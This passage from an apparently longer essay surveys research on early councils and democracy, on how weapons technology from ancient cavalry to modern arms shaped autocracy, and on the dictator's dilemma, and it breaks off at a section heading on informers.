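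Farmland quality was less closely linked to councils than to central government. In Stasavage's figures, central government existed in about 40% of societies with above-average farming potential and about 25% of the others. For councils, the shares were 66% and 55%. Good farmland seems to help explain why a society had a central government, but not whether one person controlled it.

Even a perfect count of councils would not show how common democracy was. The political scientist Federica Carugati has objected that democracy in the data Ahmed and Stasavage use "simply means the presence of a council". *Rediscovering Democracy* (Visnjic 2020) pointed out that this puts the Roman Republic in the same class as the Mesopotamian kingdom of Mari, although Rome had more in common with modern America. Mari had councils in its towns but none at the center. Karl Wittfogel, whom Bentzen and colleagues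 cite, called this kind of arrangement a "beggar's democracy", since a despot can let villagers run their own affairs without giving up any power that matters to him.

Councils also differed in who could take part. By one estimate, two thirds of the local councils in the sample had broad community participation. But women's political role became less visible at each step from household to village to central state. Sixty percent is therefore an upper estimate of how many of these societies shared power in a way that most of their members would have noticed.

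### Forty cases from archaeology

Murdock's samples are mostly small societies, so they provide limited evidence about ancient cities and empires. Richard Blanton and Lane Fargher compared 30 premodern states in 2008 and found that rulers shared less power when they relied on external revenue. Feinman and colleagues tested this and several rival explanations on their 40 observations of 31 polities, whose populations ranged from a few thousand to tens of millions. The cases include Athens, Angkor, Mohenjo-daro in the Indus Valley and the Zuni towns of North America.

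The team agreed on 27 proxies for how a society was governed and sorted them under six questions. Four questions concern the concentration of power: where leaders made decisions, who made those decisions, whether institutions restrained leaders, and how official art and inscriptions presented them. The other two concern inclusion: whether ordinary people could gather and be heard, and how easily they could get information. Most proxies score 1 for the autocratic answer and 0 for the collective one, with 0.5 for some intermediate cases. The autocracy index is the sum of the average scores for the six questions and runs from 0 to 6.

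The team scores where leaders made decisions by averaging six proxies. A hypothetical city might have a walled central precinct (1) and a palace (1) in which the ruler decides everything (1). The palace is 100 times the size of an average house, which scores 0.5 on one proxy and 1 on another, a yes-or-no measure of whether it is more than five times as large. Villages outside the city have their own meeting places (0). The average is 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75. If nobody had excavated the villages, the team would average the other five proxies and get 0.9. Gaps in the evidence can therefore shift a score, though not by much on a scale of 6.

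The team then used R² to compare the index with other features of each society, one at a time.

| Feature | R² with the autocracy index | Observations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ritual centered on spectacle rather than participation | 0.585 | 39 |
| External revenue | 0.537 | 40 |
| Officials chosen by merit (less common in autocracies) | 0.533 | 31 |
| Inequality in house sizes | 0.392 | 20 |
| Inequality in burials and valuable goods | 0.367 | 40 |
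| Number of levels in the political hierarchy | 0.166 | 35 |
| Population (logarithmic) | 0.112 | 40 |
| Time since farming began in the region | 0.047 | 39 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the old theory that farming led to large populations, and large populations to strong rulers. Time since the start of farming has almost no relation to autocracy. Population is somewhat related to it, but there were many large societies that shared power and many small autocratic ones. None of the three regions in the sample (the Americas, Asia and Europe) was consistently more autocratic than the others. Athens and Republican Rome in Europe, and Monte Albán, Tlaxcala and the Iroquois in the Americas, all came out as relatively collective.

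Teotihuacan, near present-day Mexico City, shows how archaeologists make such a judgment without written records. Excavators who tunneled under its three largest pyramids found offerings and sacrificial victims but no royal tomb, Feinman explained in Scientific American. The pyramids have room at the top for 10 or 12 people to meet, and the city's murals show groups of unnamed officials. This evidence counts against archaeologists' earlier assumption that only a despot could have made people build the giant pyramids. Classic Maya temples, by contrast, often held a king's grave and had room at the top for two or three people. Feinman connects the difference with revenue. Maya lords controlled a river trade in goods such as jade, cacao and obsidian, while Teotihuacan probably depended on its inhabitants' labor and produce. Stasavage is more cautious, noting that archaeologists don't know exactly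 how Teotihuacan's people governed themselves.

Some of the high correlations in the table may partly reflect how the variables are defined. The index is higher if public art glorifies a dynasty, and the measure of ritual is higher if the ruler is its central figure, so both may be measuring the same royal propaganda. External revenue includes slavery and forced labor, which creates a similar problem. Feinman describes how an autocrat can turn free farmers, whose cooperation he needs, into laborers on an estate he controls, in which case autocracy has produced the external revenue. However, the revenue finding agrees with Blanton and Fargher's, which makes the link itself more credible.

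The coauthors also scored the cases themselves, mostly in their own areas of expertise, and revised the proxies as they went. Seven of the 40 observations are of Rome at different dates, so the sample has fewer than 40 independent cases. The larger ethnographic sample gives a different result on inequality, since social stratification was about as common in societies with councils as in those without.

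We can't use any of this work to estimate how common autocracy was. Feinman and colleagues chose places that team members knew well. Suppose that of 100 ancient polities, 20 shared power and 80 were autocracies, and that researchers studied 10 of each. Half of their sample would share power, compared with a fifth of all 100. The link between revenue and autocracy might still appear in such a sample, but the proportion of autocracies would be wrong. The actual sample contains no African polity, so it leaves out Egypt under the pharaohs, one of the longest-lasting autocracies in history. In Field Museum's *New study shows democracy has deep global roots* (2026), Stasavage says only that democracy and autocracy were both widespread in the ancient world.

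### Counting societies or people

Garfinkel's claim that nearly all states were dictatorships seems to conflict with Stasavage's conclusion that early democracy was about as common as autocracy. The difference comes partly from how they define democracy and partly from what they count.

How common shared rule appears depends on whether we count societies or people. In a hypothetical world, 15 societies of 10,000 people each govern themselves through councils, and five autocratic empires have 10 million people each. Shared rule is then the norm in 75% of societies, but only 0.3% of people live under it (150,000 out of 50.15 million). If one of the empires conquers 10 of the small societies, the share of societies with shared rule falls by 25 percentage points, from 75% to 50%, while the share of people living under it falls by only 0.2 points, from 0.3% to 0.1%.

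Counting societies is better for finding out what kinds of government people can create and maintain, since each society is a separate attempt, while counting people is better for judging what life under government has usually been like. Foragers would dominate a count by years because they occupy most of human history, but there were too few of them at any time to dominate a count by people.

Small societies may be a poor basis for predictions about large modern states, however we count them. How useful they are depends on whether early democracy disappeared because of large size itself or because of something that usually came with it.

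### Why early democracy declined

Stasavage argues that early democracy died out in many places as societies grew, rulers found better ways to monitor production, and people found it harder to leave.

Size mattered because council members had to meet in person, and a kingdom could not assemble in an afternoon as a village could. Sending representatives only reduced the problem, since they still had to travel and the people at home had to monitor them. Many medieval European towns gave their representatives binding instructions about what they could accept, so a representative had to go home and ask if the king wanted something else. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Stasavage says that England abandoned this practice from about the 1330s and moved toward majority decisions that bound everybody. This made it possible to govern a large country through a parliament, but towns could no longer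 stay out of a decision they disliked, as a Huron village could.

Inventions that people usually regard as progress improved monitoring. Writing let officials send reports over long distances and keep records for years, and geometry helped them survey fields. Intensive farming made the landscape more orderly and the harvest easier for an outsider to assess. Yields per hectare in ancient Egypt, Sumer and China were three or four times those of medieval England, and all three societies had strong bureaucracies. European rulers could not map soil properly until the 19th century. Stasavage thinks this backwardness helped assemblies survive in Europe.

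The ethnographic data give some support to this part of the account. About a third of the societies had bureaucrats, full-time officials from outside the ruler's family. Among the societies without bureaucrats, those that had councils had noticeably more variable land than those that didn't. This difference disappeared among societies with bureaucrats, as we would expect if officials can substitute for a council. But the sample included so few societies with bureaucrats that a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

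The chance to leave depended partly on how crowded the land was. In Stasavage's data on 172 Native American groups in western North America, more than three quarters of those with between 0.2 and 1 person per square mile had councils. The share fell steadily as density rose, and no group above 25 people per square mile had one. Councils were also less common among the most thinly spread groups, probably because it was hard to get everyone together.

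Geography could trap people even where the population was small. In 1970 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro proposed that early states formed where people had nowhere else to go, as in the Nile valley, with desert on both sides. Stasavage sees a similar pattern in eastern North America. Huron and Iroquois villages moved every 10 to 40 years anyway, so a discontented group could split off. In the southeast, from about 1000 CE, people farmed rich river valleys surrounded by poorer land, and their societies became more hierarchical. A French traveler who lived among the Natchez in the 1720s reported that when one chief died, his people strangled two of his wives and buried them with him, along with several servants.

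Conquest spread autocracy further. Like the caliphs, other conquerors inherited a bureaucracy and stopped governing by consultation. Visnjic notes that larger autocracies also overran many early democracies. This may help explain why democracy nearly disappeared from the record of large states, even if few peoples chose to give it up.

Visnjic accepts that all three of Stasavage's factors mattered but doubts that early democracy always needed them. The Roman Republic was large, and many Greek democracies did not tax their citizens directly, so their leaders had little reason to worry about hidden harvests. Feinman and colleagues found a weak correlation with population, which is another reason not to treat size as decisive.

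Their result for officials looks like an even greater problem for Stasavage, one of the coauthors. He treats bureaucracy as the autocrat's substitute for a council, but in their sample merit-based bureaucracies went with shared power. The two studies may measure different things. In the ethnographic data, the ruler chooses the bureaucrats, while merit-based officials in the archaeological study earn their positions and follow rules that don't depend on the ruler's wishes. When Rome changed from a republic to an empire, for example, appointees loyal to the emperor replaced elected officials. A government can have many officials without becoming an autocracy if the ruler doesn't control their careers.

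Timing may matter for the same reason. Stasavage argues that people already used to governing through an assembly can jointly create and supervise a bureaucracy, as the English Parliament did in the 18th century. If the bureaucracy comes first, the ruler has less need to call an assembly. On this view, autocracy becomes likely when rulers can gather information and enforce decisions through people who answer only to them, not whenever societies stop resisting it.

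Early democracy may also have made some modern countries more democratic. Bentzen and colleagues compared how local societies used to choose their headmen with how democratic 106 countries were between 1990 and 2010. On a scale from −10 to 10, countries where all the recorded societies had used election or consensus scored about 4 points higher than countries where none had. Most of this gap reflected differences between world regions, and within regions it shrank to 1.6 points, which could be chance. But for societies within 400 kilometers of the present capital, the difference within regions was 4.3 points. Bentzen and colleagues infer that local traditions influenced national government where the people who held them were powerful enough.

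Ahmed and Stasavage chose the 400-kilometer limit because it fitted the data best, which probably makes the result look stronger than it is, though most of the other limits they tried gave results in the same direction. They don't expect early councils to lead to democracy today, since the conditions that favored them have changed. Many of the societies in their sample have also disappeared or lost their influence, so they could hardly have passed their political traditions on to modern states.

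### Countries and people in 2025

Counting countries still gives a different result from counting people. In Nord and colleagues' V-Dem figures for the end of 2025, democracies made up 49% of countries but had only 26% of the world's population, so the average autocracy had about 2.7 times as many people as the average democracy. India, with roughly 18% of the world's people, accounts for much of the gap. If V-Dem reclassified it as a democracy, the share of people living in democracies would rise to about 44%, while the share of countries would barely change.

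The gap between this 49% and the 60% of ethnographic societies that had councils is not evidence that democracy has declined, because V-Dem counts modern democracies and almost none of the ethnographic societies would have qualified. Garfinkel's prediction concerns the share of people who live in democracies, so a change of regime in one or two very large countries could do more to confirm or refute it than changes in dozens of small ones.

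## Weapons and regimes: historical cases and statistical tests

Weapons are one of the oldest explanations for why a few people held power in some periods and many shared it in others. If only a few people can afford or operate the best weapons, those few should rule, and if ordinary people can fight well, rulers should have to bargain with them. The theory that weapons kept foragers equal is one version, but most are about states.

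### From Aristotle to Orwell

Aristotle wrote in *Politics* that horsemen governed the first Greek states that no longer had kings, because foot soldiers were of little use until they learned to fight in formation. As cities grew and came to rely on infantry, more men gained a share in government. He also argued that country suited to cavalry tends to have a strong oligarchy, because only rich men can keep horses. Heavy infantry leads to a second form of oligarchy, since this service also suits the rich better than the poor. He called light-armed troops and the navy "wholly democratic". Rulers don't choose whether their land suits horses, so Aristotle's rule about cavalry relies on the kind of outside cause that modern researchers look for.

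Athens is the usual example of a democratic navy. An anonymous Athenian writer of the 5th century BCE argued that the poor deserved their power because they rowed the ships. A trireme, the standard warship, needed about 170 rowers, so a fleet of 200 needed about 34,000 men. But Athens built its great fleet about 25 years after the reforms that founded its democracy. Rowing may help explain why poorer citizens gained more power later, but not how democracy began. Corinth also had a strong navy but was an oligarchy.

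The sociologist Stanislav Andreski made the idea more exact in the 1950s with his military participation ratio, the proportion of a society's members who serve in its armed forces. He argued that inequality tends to fall when this ratio is high, because rulers must reward the people who fight for them, and to rise when a small force of specialists can do the fighting. Hariri and Wingender (2025) point out in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* that Andreski identified cheap rifles as the technical requirement for mass conscription.

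In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, two months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell proposed that ages tend toward despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make. When it is cheap and simple, he wrote, "the common people have a chance". He counted tanks, battleships and bombers among the tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades among the democratic ones. He expected people to find exceptions.

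Orwell's and Andreski's rules disagree about the trireme. It was so expensive that rich Athenians had to help pay for the fleet, so by Orwell's rule it should have favored the few. By Andreski's rule it favored the many, because it needed a crowd of rowers. The rules disagree in the opposite direction about the machine gun, since a government can buy one cheaply and a few men can use it to hold off thousands. For a ruler who can pay, the number of willing people a weapon requires probably matters more than its price.

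### The stirrup and the knight

The historian Lynn White made the most famous attempt to trace a political order to a single device. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), he argued that the stirrup reached western Europe in the early 8th century and made possible a new way of fighting. A rider braced in stirrups could hold a lance under his arm and strike with the whole weight of a charging horse. White thought the Frankish leader Charles Martel saw the advantage and wanted many such horsemen. Horses, armor and years of training were expensive, so Charles seized church land and gave it to followers who agreed to fight on horseback. In White's account, these grants created a class of armed landholders who ruled the peasants around them, and this was the origin of feudalism.

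Other historians soon disputed almost every step of White's argument. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton objected in 1963 that he had built a theory of social change on very thin evidence. In 1970 Bernard Bachrach noted that few warrior graves of the period contain stirrups, and that sieges, where cavalry charges were no help, often decided Frankish campaigns. Pictures of riders with the lance tucked under the arm become common only around the end of the 11th century, more than 300 years after Charles. Chinese riders had stirrups by the 4th century, but China had a centralized bureaucracy for much of the time that followed. White himself had written that a new device allows people to change but does not force them to.

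Little evidence still supports the claim that the stirrup produced feudalism. But Orwell's rule doesn't depend on that claim, because warhorses were expensive with or without stirrups, and the cavalry Aristotle wrote about had none.

Knights pose another problem for the rule. They were few and their equipment was costly, yet medieval kings were weak. A baron with a castle and his own armed followers could defy the king, and in 1215 English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta. Artillery that could break castle walls later strengthened the crown against the nobles. The historian William McNeill made the same argument about Japan and the Safavid Empire in Persia. Costly weapons can therefore restrain a ruler if several hundred families own them independently, as Olson's theory of dispersed force would suggest, but they favor dictatorship when only the ruler can afford them.

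### Muskets, money and men

Gunpowder affected ordinary people more slowly and less directly. *The Perils of Modern Arms*, by Hariri and Wingender, summarizes the usual account of western Europe. Soldiers needed little training to use a musket, but muskets worked best when many men fired together, so winning required large armies. States had to hire officials to recruit and supply these armies and to collect the taxes that paid for them. Rulers also borrowed. In return for their money, lenders wanted legal rights and taxpayers wanted representation. In the 19th century, under the threat of revolution, governments extended the vote to people with less property.

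*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2012) has data on the size of the armed forces of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, focusing on years when they were at war.

| Century | Average size of forces at war | Average share of population |
|---|---:|---:|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

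Armed forces grew fivefold between the 17th and 19th centuries, but the share of people serving in them hardly changed. So rulers in the age of the musket probably needed their subjects' money more than their service. Recruiters looked for men poor enough to accept miserable pay, or hired foreigners. About half of the Dutch Republic's soldiers were foreign, and foreigners made up more than four fifths of the men under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War. Several states had conscription well before the French Revolution, but the better-off could usually find an exemption or pay a replacement. The people who paid for wars had much more bargaining power than those who fought them, which helps to explain why early parliaments represented property owners.

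Onorato and colleagues found no general increase after 1789 in the size of great-power armies or in the share of the population that served, although many scholars date the mass army from the French Revolution. The revolutionary government called on the whole nation to fight in 1793, but this was an emergency measure, and Napoleon went back to a system in which rich men could buy replacements.

### Railways and the mass army

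The main obstacle to a larger army was food. Supplies were hard to carry, so armies had always taken much of what they needed from the land they crossed. Napoleon's troops moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. An army of a million could not have lived this way for long. Railways made it possible to feed such an army, and the telegraph let commanders direct it. France was the first country to make significant military use of railways, in its Italian campaign of 1859.

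An army that size was too expensive to hire. Suppose a country has 1,000 workers who each earn 100. It can pay 20 of them to be soldiers with a tax of about 2% on the rest. If it needs 200 soldiers, the other 800 workers have to pay 25% of their income to cover wages alone. Conscription avoids most of this tax by taking labor directly. But conscripts can hide, desert or fight badly, and people are more willing to serve if they believe everyone else must. Austria ended the legal privileges of the wealthy in conscription in 1868, and Russia did so in 1874. Britain introduced universal conscription in 1916 and the United States in 1917.

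Onorato and colleagues estimated the size of the change by comparing each country with itself over time. After 1859, wartime forces were about 2 million men larger on average, and the share of the population serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming effective, forces were about 1.2 million smaller than in the preceding period, and the share was 2 points lower. When they used the length of each country's railways instead of dates, every extra 1,000 kilometers of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops, or 32,000 to 35,000 after allowing for population, income, literacy, democracy and a trend over time.

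Governments that wanted big armies might have built more railways, which would reverse cause and effect. Onorato and colleagues reply that threatened governments tended to nationalize railways, and that governments that did so built less new track than private companies did elsewhere. The two world wars are a bigger difficulty, because railways made armies of millions possible but states raised them only for exceptional wars. Leaving out either the First World War or countries such as Germany and Russia changes the results little, but leaving out both world wars changes them considerably.

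The evidence about the end of the mass army is weaker. Countries with cruise missiles mobilized a share of their population that was 1.3 percentage points smaller, or about 3 points smaller in the versions with more controls. But great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the countries that acquired cruise missiles also acquired other new weapons. Using nuclear weapons as the measure gives similar results, so the data can't separate the effects of the two. There is also direct testimony that, from the late 1970s, Soviet planners feared American long-range precision weapons would defeat their plan to send a mass army quickly across Europe.

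### What the soldiers got

Onorato and colleagues explain the size of armies, but linking army size to democracy requires a further argument. Von Knebel reports that most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around the time of major wars. The economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni explain this with a version of the commitment problem. A government that makes promises to its soldiers during a war could break them once it no longer needs the soldiers, and giving them the vote secures those promises.

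Britain fits well with the idea that military service leads to wider voting rights. It began conscripting men in 1916 and in 1918 gave the vote to nearly all adult men, many of whom had previously been too poor to qualify. The same law gave the vote to most women over 30, who had not been conscripted, so military service can't be the whole explanation.

Other countries had mass armies without democracy. Prussia made conscription universal in law in 1813, Japan in 1873 and China in 1953. A ruler who needs many soldiers has to offer them something, but not necessarily a vote. Onorato and colleagues suggest that mass mobilization requires equal rights among those who serve, however limited those rights are. In the 1940s, the Chinese communists recruited peasants after land reform had abolished landlords' privileges. The peasants received land and status but no way to remove their new rulers.

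Democracy has also survived the end of the mass army in some places. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither has taken the vote away from the people it stopped drafting. A defender of the weapons hypothesis can reply that both governments still needed workers and taxpayers, or that institutions take a long time to decay. Even so, losing the mass army was not enough to end an established democracy within half a century.

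### Twenty-nine weapons and two centuries

In *Jumping the Gun* (2023), the political scientist Jacob Hariri and the economist Asger Wingender tested a more specific claim, that better weapons protect autocrats from their own people. They traced the spread of 29 military technologies among independent countries from 1820 to 2010, in six classes: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, attack aircraft and combat helicopters.

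Weapons improved greatly over the period. A skilled soldier with a flintlock musket could fire two or three times a minute and hit a target at most 75 meters away, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023). By 2011 the Syrian government was using combat helicopters against protesters.

Their measure of a country's arms is a simple count:

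arms level = number of listed technologies that the state uses or has replaced with something better in the same class

The list published in 2025 divides small arms into seven steps, from the flintlock to the assault rifle, and machine guns into two. A state with assault rifles and automatic machine guns but nothing heavier therefore scores 9. The score doesn't measure how many weapons the state has, but governments usually replace old models quickly. Russia, for example, adopted a new rifle in 1891 and made two million of them within five years.

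Weapons spread faster than wealth. Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* (2024) reports that in 2010 the poorest countries had lower incomes per person than the richest countries did in 1820, but on average they had as many of the arms technologies it lists as the richest countries did in the 1960s.

Among autocracies with similar incomes, those with more advanced weapons than the median were half as likely to democratize as the others. For example, if the less well-armed autocracies had a 2% chance of democratizing each year and the better-armed ones had a 1% chance, about 33% of the less well-armed and 18% of the better-armed would democratize within 20 years.

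This comparison can't show that weapons were the cause. A strong autocrat may be able to buy better weapons and also be harder to overthrow, and a frightened one may buy them because he expects a revolt. To address this problem, Hariri and Wingender used other countries' weapons as an instrumental variable, giving nearer countries more weight. A ruler surrounded by well-armed states tends to acquire modern arms sooner, whether or not he fears his own subjects. In a simplified example, one foreign state is 500 kilometers away and has 20 technologies, and another is 2,000 kilometers away and has 10. The nearer state counts four times as much, so the weighted average is (4 × 20 + 10) ÷ 5 = 18. If the two states changed places, it would be 12.

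Using this method, they estimated that autocracies with the most advanced arms are about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democratic in a given year than those with the least advanced, and about 14 points less likely over ten years. They also found that economic development makes democracy more likely, so when a country grows richer while its government buys better weapons, the two effects oppose each other.

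### Checking the result

The instrument is the weak point, because foreign weapons may also affect a country's politics directly. Well-armed neighbors may start wars, and a war can bring down a dictator or give him an excuse for repression. Hariri and Wingender later found that a country adopted a new weapon about three years sooner if a neighbor had adopted it early, which they interpret as a response to threat. This helps explain why the instrument predicts a country's weapons, but it also suggests that the instrument partly measures danger from abroad.

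Hariri and Wingender reported that their checks found no relation between the instrument and income, trade, wars between states or lesser military disputes. Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) tested this differently in an independent replication, *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*. They shuffled the instrument's values at random 1,000 times and counted how often a shuffled version was as closely related to each outcome as the real one. This never happened for trade or military disputes, but it happened once for income and 21 times for wars. By this test, the instrument is related to all four.

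The main estimates already control for income, so the links with war and military disputes are more worrying. The test has a weakness, though, because Sen and colleagues shuffled the finished instrument instead of rebuilding it 1,000 times, which would have taken their computers about ten days. Real foreign arms levels rise gradually and are similar within a region, as are income and trade. Shuffling destroys these patterns, so the shuffled versions may be too easy to beat.

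The main results held up better. When Sen and colleagues gave recent technologies more weight than old ones, the estimates stayed similar, though some became less certain. Leaving out one country, one decade or one region of the world at a time didn't change the overall finding either. The link between advanced arms and fewer transitions to democracy is therefore fairly secure, but it is less certain how much of it the arms themselves cause.

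### When protest works

Hariri and Wingender have since extended the data to 2023 and added armed drones. A version published in April 2026, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023*, covers 31 technologies, including ballistic missiles.

With the data to 2023, they could look at what happened in autocracies after resistance movements began, using movements since 1900. They divided the autocracies by whether their weapons were more or less advanced than the median, after allowing for income and other differences. In the less well-armed autocracies, the chance of becoming democratic was 15 percentage points higher a year after a movement began, and it stayed above normal for the next four years. In the better-armed ones, the first-year increase was too small to distinguish from zero, and there was no increase after that.

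This result supports the proposed mechanism more directly than a comparison of regimes does, because it shows similar events leading to different outcomes. However, people don't rebel at random, and may be more likely to try where the government already looks weak. Popular uprisings contributed to about two thirds of successful transitions to democracy between 1820 and 2010, so weapons that defeat uprisings would block a common route to democracy.

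The gap between better-armed and worse-armed autocracies appeared mostly before the Second World War and after 1989. Hariri and Wingender suggest that the Cold War was different. One possible reason is that the United States and the Soviet Union supported friendly dictators and armed the opponents of hostile ones, so a regime's survival depended less on its own arsenal.

Advanced arms also made every kind of regime change less likely except military coups. We would expect this if weapons protect a ruler from people who don't have them, but not from the officers who control them.

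### Coercive imbalance

Hariri and Wingender quote Orwell's rule with approval, but their explanation for these results differs from his. A tank costs far more than a musket, but it does far more damage per dollar and per soldier. The modern assault rifle costs the American government only about 2.5 times what a flintlock did in the early 19th century. For the same military spending, countries with more advanced arms have fewer soldiers. Modern weapons have therefore made coercion cheaper and less labor-intensive, so a poor government can afford a good deal of it.

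*Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, published in *The Journal of Politics*, uses the term "coercive imbalance" for a state that has acquired sophisticated arms without the social and economic modernization that accompanied them in western Europe. There, the same industries produced both the arms and the modernization. Krupp and Vickers were steelmakers before they made guns, and Henry Bessemer developed his process for mass-producing steel because he wanted stronger artillery. As governments gained new weapons, their subjects gained the wealth and organization to demand political rights. Rulers elsewhere imported artillery long before their countries had steelworks.

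The imbalance also weakened the older bargain in which rulers granted representation in return for taxes and conscripts. A ruler who could defend himself with a small, well-equipped force had less reason to make that bargain or to build an efficient administration. Using data from 1850 to 2010, Hariri and Wingender found that larger imbalances led to less democracy, more violent repression, fewer censuses and more corrupt officials. They again used the geographical spread of weapons to identify the causal effect, so the doubts about that method apply here too.

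The finding on officials helps distinguish two ways of ruling without consent. The Chinese emperors Stasavage describes relied on a capable bureaucracy instead of a council. A ruler with a coercive imbalance in his favor may have neither a capable bureaucracy nor a council, because he needs less from his subjects.

Hariri and Wingender cite research by Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo showing that autocracies with more soldiers per inhabitant are also less likely to become democratic. If needing soldiers forced rulers to share power, as in the mass-army argument, these autocracies should be more likely to democratize. The effect probably depends on what the soldiers are for. Men drafted to fight a foreign enemy can demand something in return, while a large standing force that lives on the regime's pay can be its main defense against everyone else.

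### Armed citizens

Von Knebel reports a weak link between gun ownership and democracy, which needs explaining if cheap weapons help ordinary people against rulers. Libyans owned about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but their 2011 uprising still needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Yemen is not a democracy although guns are common there, and Japan is a democracy with very few guns.

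Defenders of the idea answer that armed citizens who couldn't defeat a government might still make repression dangerous enough that it would rather avoid the fight. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, their guns would raise the cost of repression even if a revolution was sure to fail. This effect could exist in some countries and still be hard to detect in a worldwide comparison, because people also buy guns where the state can't protect them, and dictators confiscate guns where they can.

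The weak correlation is poor evidence against Orwell because his rule concerns the dominant weapon of an age, and rifles are no longer dominant now that governments have helicopters. A fair test would need figures on private gun ownership from the time when infantry with muskets decided wars.

More powerful weapons have since spread beyond governments. Burilkov's *The democratisation of asymmetry* describes how precision-guided missiles, which only powerful militaries once had, have reached armed groups such as the Houthis in Yemen, who have used their arsenal to disrupt shipping in the Red Sea. This weakens the advantage of large states, but the Houthis have a foreign sponsor and rule the territory they hold without elections. Cheap missiles held by a few militias could just as well produce several small autocracies, as Olson expected where rival factions can divide the territory.

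### Soldiers who refused

A government's weapons are useful against a crowd only if someone is willing to fire them. In Petrograd in February 1917, troops shot demonstrators on a Sunday, and the next morning soldiers from one of the regiments involved mutinied. Much of the garrison joined them within a day, and the tsar abdicated that week. Many of the soldiers were recent conscripts waiting to go to the front. The mass army had filled the capital with armed men who had much in common with the crowd.

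Iran in 1979 is a harder case for the view that advanced arms protect autocrats. The shah had bought some of the best equipment in the world, including F-14 fighters, modern tanks and attack helicopters. After a year of protests and growing desertion, the army's commanders declared themselves neutral on February 11, and his government collapsed. In the Philippines in 1986, Ferdinand Marcos sent tanks toward two rebel military camps in Manila. Civilians blocked the road, the crews would not drive through them, and more of the armed forces changed sides until Marcos fled. The Philippines became a democracy and Iran did not, so the military's refusal to use force can end a dictatorship without determining what kind of government replaces it.

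Hariri and Wingender's estimates already include cases like these, since they average over armies that obeyed and armies that didn't. But their data record which weapons a state had, not whether its soldiers would use them. Security spending isn't a reliable measure of a state's capacity for repression either. A formal model in *Strength in Numbers* shows that when the security services are corrupt, higher spending can go with a weaker capacity for repression.

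Better weapons reduce the number of soldiers a ruler needs. If he can hold the capital with a few thousand men in armored vehicles instead of 50,000 with rifles, he can choose them for loyalty and pay them well rather than rely on ordinary recruits. But he still needs those few thousand to obey, and some may refuse. In February 2011, two Libyan air force pilots flew their jets to Malta and said they had been ordered to bomb protesters. Only weapons that needed no crew would remove this check entirely.

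Syria shows how much a regime's survival can depend on whether its soldiers will fight. After 2011 many soldiers deserted, but enough loyal units remained, with aircraft and foreign help, to keep Bashar al-Assad in power for 13 years. When rebels attacked in late November 2024, he still had tanks, jets and helicopters that they could not match. But his allies were busy elsewhere, his badly paid troops abandoned their positions, and the government fell in less than two weeks.

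## Information technology and rulers: natural experiments

A ruler whose soldiers may refuse to fight has two information problems. He needs to know what his soldiers and other subjects are thinking before they act, and what people own. He also needs to keep his opponents from acting together, since a million people who hate the government in private are little danger to it if none of them expects the others to turn out. These needs can conflict, because a free press and open meetings would show him how much discontent there was but would also help discontented people find one another. Ignorance of what people own may have led some rulers to govern with councils, as Ahmed and Stasavage argue, but a council is less help in discovering who wants to overthrow them.

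### What frightened people will say

In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, so the less he knows about what they think. Wintrobe concluded that a dictator has more reason to be afraid as his power grows.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) begins with the last rally of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Communist ruler of Romania, held in December 1989, four days before his death. He spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to condemn unrest in the city of Timișoara. Party officials had assembled the crowd, and in 1968 tens of thousands of people had cheered him in the same square. This time the crowd jeered, and the video shows his shock. State television was carrying the speech live, so viewers across the country learned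 at the same moment that other people hated him too.

Gehlbach and colleagues built a model to find out whether repression really makes a ruler less secure. Neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether he is popular. People always cheer a popular ruler, and they sometimes cheer an unpopular one out of fear. Let p be the chance that he is popular, as both sides see it beforehand, and q the chance that people cheer him if he is not. Once they have cheered, the chance that he is popular is

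p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q)

Repression raises q, which makes cheering less informative. It also lowers the cost of calling out the security forces, because the ruler already pays them. A revolt succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not called them out. Suppose p is 40%, and the opposition revolts unless it is at least 70% sure that he is popular. The table uses invented values for q and for the cost of calling out the forces, expressed as a share of what staying in power is worth to him.

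| Repression | Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler (q) | Chance that he is popular, given cheers | Cost of calling out the forces | Result after cheers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Mild | 20% | 77% | 90% | The opposition believes the cheers and stays quiet |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 60% | He does nothing and the opposition revolts |
| Severe | 90% | 43% | 20% | He calls out the forces and nobody revolts |

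The moderately repressive ruler would keep 40% of the value of power if he called out his forces. He has a 57% chance of surviving if he does nothing, so he takes that risk. The severely repressive ruler knows even less about his popularity, but he keeps enough of the value of power after calling out his forces that he can do so every time. Wintrobe was therefore right that fear keeps rulers from learning how popular they are, but the most feared ruler isn't necessarily the least secure. The model assumes that the forces obey, however, and the Romanian army did not.

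A ruler can ease the dilemma by holding an election that he might lose. In the moderate case, his best plan is to rig it so that he always wins if he is popular and wins 57% of the time if he isn't. A victory then makes the opposition 70% sure that he is popular, which is just enough to prevent a revolt, and his chance of surviving rises from 57% to 82%. This may be another reason for the staged elections that Dyer noticed, but it works only if the ruler can lose. Ceaușescu allowed only officially approved candidates, so his victories could not convince anyone that he was popular.

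In the model, the ruler and the opposition know equally little about how popular the ruler is. A ruler who secretly knew that he was popular would never need to call out his forces, so rulers have good reason to seek private information about their popularity.

### Informers and trust

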